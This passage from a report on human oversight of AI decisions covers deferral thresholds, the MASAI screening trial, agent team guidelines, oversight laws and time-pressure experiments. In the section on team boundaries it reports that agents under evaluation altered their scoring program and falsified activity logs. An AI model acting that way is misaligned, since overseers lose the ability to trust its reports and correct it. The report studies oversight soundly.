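If the AI would get only 75% of those 300 cases right, it would score 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 90.4% alone. Deferral adds three percentage points, or 30 correct decisions, and this gain depends on people being more accurate than the AI on the difficult cases it defers. If people would get 90% of the other 700 right, they would score 88.5% alone, and the team would achieve synergy.

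Where to put the threshold depends partly on calibration. An AI is well calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, in 90% of those to which it gives 90%, and so on. If people are right 85% of the time whatever the case, a threshold of 85% gives the most correct decisions. But people's time also costs money, so passing on a case is worthwhile only if

(people's accuracy − AI's accuracy) × cost of an error > cost of a review

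In the example, people are 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 300 difficult cases. If a review costs €5 and an error costs €100, each review saves €10 on average, so it is worth paying for. If an error costs only €40, a review saves €4, which is less than it costs. Whoever sets the cost of an error therefore also decides how many people get a human decision. An insurer that counts only its own losses will send fewer cases to human review than one that also counts its customers' losses.

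The table shows that bad calibration can eliminate the gain. It assumes that people get 90% of the easy cases and 85% of the difficult ones right.

| Arrangement | Cases the AI settles | Cases people take | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 1,000 | 885 |
| AI alone | 1,000 | 0 | 904 |
| Deferral with good confidence scores | 700 | 300 | 934 |
| AI overconfident on 200 difficult cases | 900 | 100 | 914 |
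| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 700 | 300 | 898 |

An overconfident AI keeps difficult cases that people would have handled better. In the fourth row, this removes two thirds of the gain, and if the AI were overconfident on all 300 difficult cases, it would remove all of it. The team can fix this by raising the threshold or recalibrating the scores, as long as the AI still gives difficult cases lower scores than easy ones. In the last row, the AI doesn't score difficult cases lower, so no threshold can fix the problem. People get a random mixture of cases, including many that the AI would have got right, and the team does worse than the AI alone.

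A team may not notice this kind of failure. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model, already in use in hospitals, that scored only 0.63 in an outside evaluation on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Deferral makes such failures particularly hard to see because nobody looks at the cases the AI settles. Even when everything works, the AI gets 21 of the 700 wrong. In the hybrid confirmation tree, at least one person judges every case, so some of those errors would cause a disagreement.

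Deferral also limits human control because the AI's confidence score determines which cases reach the people on the team, even though they may have full authority to overrule the AI. If they see its low-confidence answer along with the case, the AI is again advising them, and the 85% may no longer hold.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Few ways of dividing cases between people and AI have been properly tested in practice. The best example is the Swedish MASAI trial, in which the AI determined how many radiologists read each examination, but no woman got her result from the AI alone.

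*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sixteen radiologists read the images and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

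In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 (7.2% of the total), and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, and radiologists were told to do this only at the end of the reading. The 368 examinations that the software failed to score had standard double reading. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

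This procedure specifies what the AI settles, when people see its marks, and what happens when it fails. These are most of the questions that "the AI only advises" leaves open.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
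| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings than in standard double reading and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 0.88 times that of the standard group, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which the trial narrowly did.

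ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the following years, but the same data are compatible with an 18% increase, so they do not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers either would have been found at a later screening, when some would have been harder to treat, or would never have caused harm. Detecting the harmless ones is overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report some reassuring evidence on this. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured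 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped, because the trial changed the number of readers, introduced risk scores and marked suspicious areas all at once. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make them more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low ones. This shift in threshold was part of the design, unlike the one Benk and Miller found, and that is better for human control. Only a trial that separated the elements could show how much the shift contributed.

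Radiologists were told to recall women the AI placed in the "extra-high risk" group, about the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 examinations in this group, or about 255. Hernström and colleagues take this as proof of how important it is for radiologists to have the final decision. But the instruction has a weakness. It doesn't define "obvious", so nobody can tell whether the radiologists followed it. The other 400 may all have been obvious false alarms, or the radiologists may have used a broader standard of their own.

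AJMC (2026) lists further limitations, including that the trial covered one country and a single screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. Over several rounds, a radiologist who knows that low-scoring examinations almost never contain cancer might start to read them less carefully, and a second radiologist no longer reads most of those examinations.

The results also do not carry over to every use of AI in screening, because the boundaries on the AI's role differ and each needs its own evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with two other prospective trials and found a detection rate 1.13 times that of standard reading, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. It advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions. In one of them, Korea's AI-STREAM, the AI assisted single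 readers, who found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.01 without. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while reading work fell by a third, though the comparison was not randomised.

### How teams write their boundaries

Hospitals can write detailed protocols because screening repeats the same task thousands of times. Office teams that work with AI agents have more varied work and usually less time to plan it. In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) offer 24 guidelines for teams of people and agents built on language models. They started with a workshop of 15 specialists, added 481 recommendations from 93 studies, and sorted the results by stage of teamwork and by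 who should act on them: the agent, the people working with it, the team's designer or the organisation.

Workshop participants wanted agents to ask for consent, avoid unsafe websites, and check with the user when uncertain, such as about whether a product is gluten-free. They did not want agents to make payments or modify files. They also noticed that control moves back and forth during a shared task, even if a person is in charge overall, so the team needs a clear way to hand it over.

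The guidelines are much more general. Each is a few words long, such as "Periodically audit human-LLM teams", and comes with suggested strategies. A team still has to decide who does the audit, how often, and what result would make it change anything. The design principles of Gonzalez and colleagues are similarly general.

Teams also have to choose between telling the agent about a limit and enforcing it. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that developers could put the agent's guidelines into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. This works only if the model follows them, whereas a payment system that blocks the agent's login works either way. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation altered the program scoring them and falsified their activity logs. For important limits, software outside the agent's reach should therefore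 handle both the enforcement and the activity logs.

In an online lesson on teams, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends a defined role for every person and agent, a written goal that people always set, and access to the information each role needs. In one exercise, the team lists every job on a project and records who leads it, who prepares it, how often it runs and how someone checks the work. Members also mark one job they would not yet give to an agent.

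This advice comes from a developer of this kind of product, but the list is a good start because it makes people write down how they will check the work. However, the team asks the AI to draft the list, including which decisions need human judgement and should stay with a person. People can correct the draft, but they will be revising an AI's proposal about the limits of AI, with all the problems of taking advice. It would be safer for them to list the decisions they want to keep before asking the AI for a draft.

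Anthropic also recommends giving agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* argues more generally that teams need both clear roles and the flexibility to change them. But proving reliability takes more evidence than most people expect. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An agent that makes no mistakes in 30 cases could therefore have an error rate of about 10%. To be confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 cases without a mistake, all of the kind it wants to hand over.

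### Turning "a human reviews it" into a rule

Suppose a travel insurer's policy is that "a human reviews all AI decisions". A claims handler who opens a list of fifty decisions and clicks "approve all" has arguably complied. The policy doesn't require the handler to read the claims, and it doesn't cover days when there are too many to read. The table shows a stricter version.

| Question | Rule | How to check it |
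|---|---|---|
| Which claims may the AI settle? | It may pay claims of up to €500 if its confidence is at least 95%. It may never refuse or reduce a claim. | Search the records for AI-only decisions outside these limits. There should be none. |
| When may handlers see its answer? | After they have entered their own decision and a reason. | Compare the times in the log. |
| Which actions need approval? | A handler must approve every refusal, every reduction and every payment over €500. | Try to make such a payment without a handler's login. The system should block it. |
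| When must it hand a claim back? | When its confidence is below 95%, a document is missing or the customer asks for a person. The claim then waits for a handler, however long the queue. | Search for claims that closed without a handler after any of these events. |
| Who can stop it? | The supervisor on duty, whose name is on the rota. All claims then go to handlers. | Hold a drill every three months and time it. |

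The AI may pay claims but not refuse them, because a wrong refusal hurts the customer, while the insurer bears the cost of a wrong payment and can find the mistake later. Another company might judge these errors differently and set other limits, but its staff and regulators could at least see what it had chosen.

The insurer also needs to check the claims that no handler sees. Each month, a senior handler could decide 100 randomly chosen AI payments again without knowing the AI's answer. If the handler disagrees with the AI on more than six, the AI stops settling claims until the team has found out why. Suppose the AI is normally right in 97% of these claims and the senior handler is always right. The check would give a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the AI's accuracy fell to 90%, the check would have an 88% chance of catching the decline in any given month. If it fell only to 95%,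 the chance would be 23%, so an insurer that wants to catch such small declines needs a larger sample.

For each decision, the insurer should record who acted on the AI's output, who could have overruled it and what the outcome was, as *Who Can Say No?* recommends. The outcome is easy to leave out because it is often known only months later, but the insurer needs it to find out whether its handlers were right to disagree with the AI.

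If 300 claims a week go to handlers and each takes ten minutes, the team needs 50 hours. If it has only 25, handlers can spend five minutes on each claim or let half of them wait. Under the rule in the table, the extra claims wait, which customers and managers will dislike. The insurer could hire another handler or raise the €500 limit. Raising the limit gives the AI more power, but openly, and the insurer can test the effect first. If the insurer does neither, handlers will be under pressure to enter a quick decision without reading the claim.

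Even a rule with good checks can't make handlers think about a claim. A handler could type "approve" and a stock reason, look at the AI's answer and move on, and the log would still show the steps in the right order. One way to test whether handlers are thinking is to slip in a few claims with known answers, give some of them wrong AI recommendations, and count how many of the wrong recommendations the handlers catch.

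### Whether written agreements change behaviour

There is very little direct evidence that writing down what an AI may settle, do or only suggest makes a difference. To evaluate their guidelines, Yurrita and colleagues asked ten more experts to imagine that something had gone wrong between a person and an AI assistant, suggest how the guidelines could have prevented it, and rate the guidelines. The experts mostly found them clear and relevant to workplaces, but less relevant to consumer services such as a travel assistant. All 25 experts in the project worked at academic institutions. The evaluation can show that the guidelines help specialists come up with ideas, but no team used them on real work.

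One of the experts liked the idea of recording an agent's failures but added that "people tend to write really bad documentation". Others worried that step-by-step explanations could lead to overreliance, so Yurrita and colleagues changed a guideline. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body could certify how autonomously an agent behaves. That could be useful to buyers, but it would certify the agent's behaviour rather than the user's.

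The evidence is better for boundaries built into the way people work. In MASAI, software sent most examinations to one radiologist, so nobody had to remember the rule, and the number of readings fell by almost half. Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing steps reduced overreliance. But neither study compared a built-in rule with the same rule on paper, so they don't show that written agreements are useless. Written agreements may matter most before anyone builds the software, when a team has to decide what the software should enforce.

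An insurer could test this fairly cheaply by giving half of its teams the sentence "a human reviews all AI decisions" and the other half the detailed rule, without changing the software for either. It could then plant the same wrong recommendations in both groups' work and count how many each group catches in a quiet week and in a busy one.

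## Legal duties to keep a person in the decision

The travel insurer in the previous section set its own limits on what its AI may do. The law also sets limits for some decisions, usually by requiring that a person take part. A rule can require only that the person be present, or it can also require competence, enough time for each case, or evidence that their involvement improves the decisions.

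### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Software for travel insurance claims probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list covers insurance only for pricing and risk assessment in life and health policies.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers to:

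- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

These abilities closely match the first half of the definition of human control, but the list omits the second half, which is actually using them. An overseer who can override the system but never reads a case could still meet every item on the list. Each item also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers room to argue about how much oversight a given system needs.

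The item on automation bias is the weakest. It requires that overseers can stay aware of the tendency, but awareness may not change what they do. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to count how often overseers accept wrong answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Article 14 doesn't settle whether a provider can comply by showing a warning slide during training or must do more, such as testing overseers with planted errors.

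Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could include time, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified.

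A second checker adds less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each would confirm one in five wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 4% of wrong matches, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will confirm 12%. Two people comparing the same blurred photographs will probably make some of the same mistakes. Requiring them to check "separately" helps, though nothing stops both from seeing the system's confidence score first. The Act's recitals add that the check should not cause unnecessary delay and that a log of the two verifications may be enough. Like the insurer's log, that log would not show whether either person looked carefully.

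The two-person rule also has a large exception. It doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings could lead to an arrest or deportation.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. For stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI embedded in products, Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028. The National Law Review counts medical devices among these products, so the later date probably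 applies to software that detects breast cancer.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Banks that use algorithms to refuse loans already have to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

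There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the right would be almost worthless if having one employee approve every output were enough to avoid it. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities reject such token involvement. They expect a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines.

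In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice addressed the same problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

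The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had only prepared a decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

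After SCHUFA, whether a loan decision is automated depends on the score's influence as well as on whether a loan officer makes the final decision. That influence is hard to measure. Suppose loan officers refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 93 without seeing the scores, the scores hardly mattered, but if they would have refused only 50, the scores account for about 45 refusals. To tell these situations apart, a bank would need officers to judge some files without the score. The Court did not require such a test and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

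The judgment also shows that accuracy and human control can conflict. If a score predicts repayment better than loan officers do, a bank that tells its officers to rely on it less will probably make more mistakes. The bank could instead accept that the score determines the outcome and meet the conditions of an exception. That would be more candid, and the applicant would at least know whose decision to challenge.

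In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, separately from the AI Omnibus, so an organisation that relies on the details above should check the current text.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law on similar decisions at work. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output.

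"Corroborate" is a stronger word than "review", but a reviewer may corroborate a recommendation with the same data that the system used. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for low productivity because a faulty scanner missed half of her parcels. A manager who checks the scanner records will find support for the recommendation, but a conversation with her supervisor might reveal the fault. The law allows either method, although only the conversation adds independent evidence.

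National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". The phrase "draws strongly" in SCHUFA poses the same difficulty, but here, once someone shows that an automated system was involved, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives employers a good reason to keep records. However, the burden-of-proof clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the main duties refer to discipline and termination. The legislature removed "deactivation" from those duties in an earlier round of amendments and may have overlooked it here. A court may have to decide whether the burden of proof shifts in every dismissal.

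The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $50 of a manager's time, the fine alone makes it worthwhile only if an employer who skips it has more than a 10% chance of being penalised. The law also allows court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, which could matter much more. But legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Enforcement now depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

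The law is also much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and mostly required notice before an employer used such a system.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's weapons policy sets no fixed point at which a person must approve an action. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The necessary judgement can therefore come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what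 to use the weapon. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government said that no single level of judgement is right for every situation.

This flexibility makes the rule hard to break, because the department decides what is appropriate and can approve very different degrees of human involvement without changing the rule's wording. However, the directive requires more evidence than the civilian laws do. According to the Department of Defense, a weapon must have demonstrated its performance and reliability under realistic conditions. But this evidence concerns the weapon, so a system could pass even if its operators had no real chance to notice that it had selected the wrong target.

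The directive also excludes non-weapon systems, arguably including software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Its argument resembles the Court's in SCHUFA. If officers approve a recommendation within twenty seconds, as in the earlier targeting case, the recommendation may in effect be the decision.

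A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether a new version exists, so the 2023 text described here may no longer be the latest. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the update would prevent attacks on friendly forces, including attacks caused by AI targeting recommendations. He was worried that faster deployment would reduce testing and give operators less opportunity to use their judgement.

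Targeting doctrine had already moved in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale in the previous section, this resembles a move from level 5, where nothing happens without approval, to level 6 or 7. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

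Congress could make the standard harder to withdraw. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027. If the bill became law, the department could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, though it might still have wide discretion over what "appropriate" means.

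### What each rule requires of the person

| Rule | Presence | Competence | Time | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer who can intervene | Yes, together with Article 26 | No minimum | Oversight must be "effective", but there is no set test |
| Two-person biometric check | Two people, with exceptions | Yes | No minimum | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, unless an exception applies | Only in guidelines | No minimum | None, though the score's influence matters after SCHUFA |
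| California's SB 947 | A person, if the employer relies primarily on the system | None specified | No minimum | None, but the employer can't use an uncorroborated output |
| US defence directive | Human judgement, possibly only before activation | Trained operators | No minimum | For the weapon, not for the operator's judgement |

None of these rules guarantees the person enough time. Nothing in California's law expressly forbids an employer from assigning one manager to corroborate 200 recommendations in an afternoon. That workload would make it harder to meet the philosophers' standard of meaningful human control, which requires the responsible person to understand what the system is doing.

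### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that duties like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and claimed that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as recognise and correct an algorithm's errors. Even so, he argues, the promise of oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept a flawed system. When the system fails, the front-line worker gets the blame, while the agency that chose it and the company that built it escape much of the responsibility.

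Under Article 22, this could happen without any bad faith. A bank whose automatic refusals are unlawful can make the process lawful by adding an employee who reads the files and has real authority to change the outcome. The bank doesn't have to show that she catches any errors, and if she catches few, applicants get almost the same decisions as before.

One reply is that human oversight is only one of several safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act refers to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include rules on accuracy and data quality. This is a fair defence of the Act if regulators enforce those other rules. It is a weaker defence of California's law, because human corroboration is that law's main protection against a wrong output.

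Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he proposes designing institutions around that fallibility, for example with collective decisions and mandates that expire. The experiments on AI advice give this view some support, since people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong and their results varied with the task and the procedure. But this doesn't justify assuming that a particular arrangement works. Although Green's first claim is too strong as a statement about all oversight, it is still a good reason to ask for evidence.

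A person may also be in the decision for reasons other than catching errors. The customer whose receipts burned with the house can explain this to a human reviewer, who then has information the AI never had. Weak evidence about people's ability to spot AI errors matters less in such cases. This is the best reply to Green, but it supports a right to appeal more than a duty to have a person approve every case. A right to appeal also helps only those who use it. If 10 of 100 wrongly refused customers appeal and the reviewer corrects eight of those refusals, 92 customers are still wrongly refused.

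Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. Public review suits a welfare office better than a private bank, but a regulator could ask either for evidence. Planted errors, as suggested for the insurer, could provide it. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%, which is precise enough to refute a claim that they catch three quarters of errors. The test would have to take place under the normal caseload.

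## Experiments on human control under time pressure

A manager who has to corroborate 200 dismissals in four hours has 72 seconds for each. None of the laws in the previous section sets a minimum time, so it matters how people treat an AI's recommendation when they have about a minute, or a few seconds, to consider it. Researchers have tested this by putting some participants under a time limit and comparing how often participants accept the AI's right and wrong answers. Time pressure increased reliance on the AI in some experiments, but reduced it or made little difference in others.

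### How a deadline could change reliance

People in a hurry may check less. A claims handler who normally reads the documents before approving a recommendation may look only at the recommendation. She will then accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, whether or not she had already formed her own view.

A deadline could also strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever information comes first. People start from that information, the anchor, and adjust away from it, which takes effort. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI's recommendation works as an anchor and that people stop adjusting sooner when time is short. Suppose a pathologist, given enough time, would say that 60% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. If she sees the AI's estimate of 80% first and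 has time for only half of her adjustment, she ends up at 70%, which is closer to the AI's estimate than her unhurried answer would be. If she starts from her own quick guess of 40% and again has time for only half of her adjustment, she ends up at 50%, which is further from the AI's estimate than her unhurried answer.

Finally, people may not have time to consider the advice. They have to read it, compare it with their own answer and decide whether to switch, and anyone who runs out of time first will keep their original answer.

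These explanations predict different results, depending on when people see the AI's answer:

| Main effect of the deadline | Advice shown with the case | Own answer first, then advice |
|---|---|---|
| Less checking | More reliance | More reliance |
| Stronger anchoring | More reliance | Less reliance |
| No time for the advice | Less reliance | Less reliance |

A deadline makes people's own judgements worse but usually doesn't affect the AI's, so a person who wants to be accurate should rely more on the AI when time is short. To show that hurried people use advice badly, and not just more, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

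### Logic puzzles with and without a timer

Swaroop and colleagues asked online participants to play doctors treating aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to use these rules to choose one medicine. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The experimenters fixed the AI's recommendations so that 60% were the best medicine, 20% were acceptable and 20% were wrong, which gave the AI an average score of 0.70.

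Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation and a short reason for it together with the puzzle. A third group answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer, a cognitive forcing step like those described earlier. A final group got a random mix of these arrangements. Participants under time pressure saw two clocks, one for the whole shift and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds for any revision. They could take longer, but the second clock then turned red and counted into negative numbers.

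In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks the whole time or without them. Overreliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

| Arrangement | Score without clocks | Score with clocks | Seconds per puzzle, without and with clocks | Overreliance, without and with clocks |
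|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76, 41 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79, 55 | 0.36, 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76, 54 | 0.50, 0.44 |

Under time pressure, overreliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 among people who saw the advice first, a statistically significant increase. Among people who answered first, it rose from 0.36 to 0.44, which Swaroop and colleagues call only marginal. The two groups differed significantly only under time pressure, when those who saw the advice first overrelied more.

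Under a deadline, overreliance rose by 0.18 when people did not answer first and by 0.08 when they did. This difference is too uncertain to show that answering first protects people from the effect of a deadline, because the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.27. Answering first may have lowered overreliance by about the same amount with and without a deadline. Overreliance rose in both conditions, as it would if people checked less. Stronger anchoring would have made people who answered first rely on the AI less, and there is no sign of that.

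Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points when the advice came first, but the average score fell by only 3 points. The AI's recommendation was not the best one in 40 of 100 puzzles, so the rise means participants copied about seven more of these recommendations. If half of the seven were acceptable medicines, which still earn half a point, the extra copying would lower the score by at most 5.4 points per 100 puzzles. The loss would be smaller because some of those participants would have chosen a poor medicine anyway. People without AI lost 15 points under time pressure. Advice therefore helped hurried people much more than it helped others, even though hurried people used it less critically.

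The averages also show why an employer might prefer to present the advice first. At the speeds in the table, a hurried participant who sees the advice first gets through about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points, compared with 22 aliens and 17 points for one who answers first. But the participant who sees the advice first also accepts about seven of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations, compared with only about four for the other. An organisation that counts completed cases might never notice these extra errors.

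### Habits that outlast the deadline

The earlier experiment, with 159 people, used the same puzzles but switched the clocks on and off between four five-minute shifts. Overreliance among people who saw the advice first was 0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Swaroop and colleagues noticed that participants who started without the clocks sped up once the clocks appeared and stayed fast after they disappeared. The shifts without clocks therefore no longer showed how people work when they have plenty of time. In those shifts, people who saw the advice first averaged 48 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 seconds in the second experiment, where participants who worked without clocks never saw them at any point.

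Practice alone could make people faster, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because participants in the second experiment also practised for 20 minutes. The five-minute shifts may have felt hurried even without a clock. If the habit is real, it matters when comparing a busy period with a quiet one, because people might carry their shortcuts from one into the other. The experiment can't show whether such habits last beyond the same half hour.

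In both experiments, most people who copied many poor recommendations in the first half also did so in the second half. Swaroop and colleagues explored how this habit related to performance in the random-mix group under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the heavy copiers scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first.

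Software could therefore learn from people's past behaviour who needs slowing down, and make only those people answer before seeing its answer. This idea rests on an exploratory result from a small group, so it needs a separate test. The software would also be deciding who has to answer first, and a team that wants people to stay in control should at least tell its members that this is happening.

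Human reviewers are useful partly because they can know things the AI doesn't, as a radiologist may know a patient's history. The puzzles didn't test this, because everything participants needed was on the screen. The task was also new to everyone and required careful reasoning from the start. Swaroop and colleagues point out that a step designed to make people think may have less effect when they are already thinking hard. In routine work, where attention drifts, answering first could help more than it did here, or people could learn to enter a token answer.

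### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to do a task from their own work: estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, after which the experts could do little more with the image.

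To count clear mistakes, Rosbach and colleagues used the 25% of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. An estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 38 of the 560 judgements with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side along with the AI. In another 29, the AI's correct estimate led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. So by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. By average error, it helped:

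| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned with AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.4 | 27.8 |
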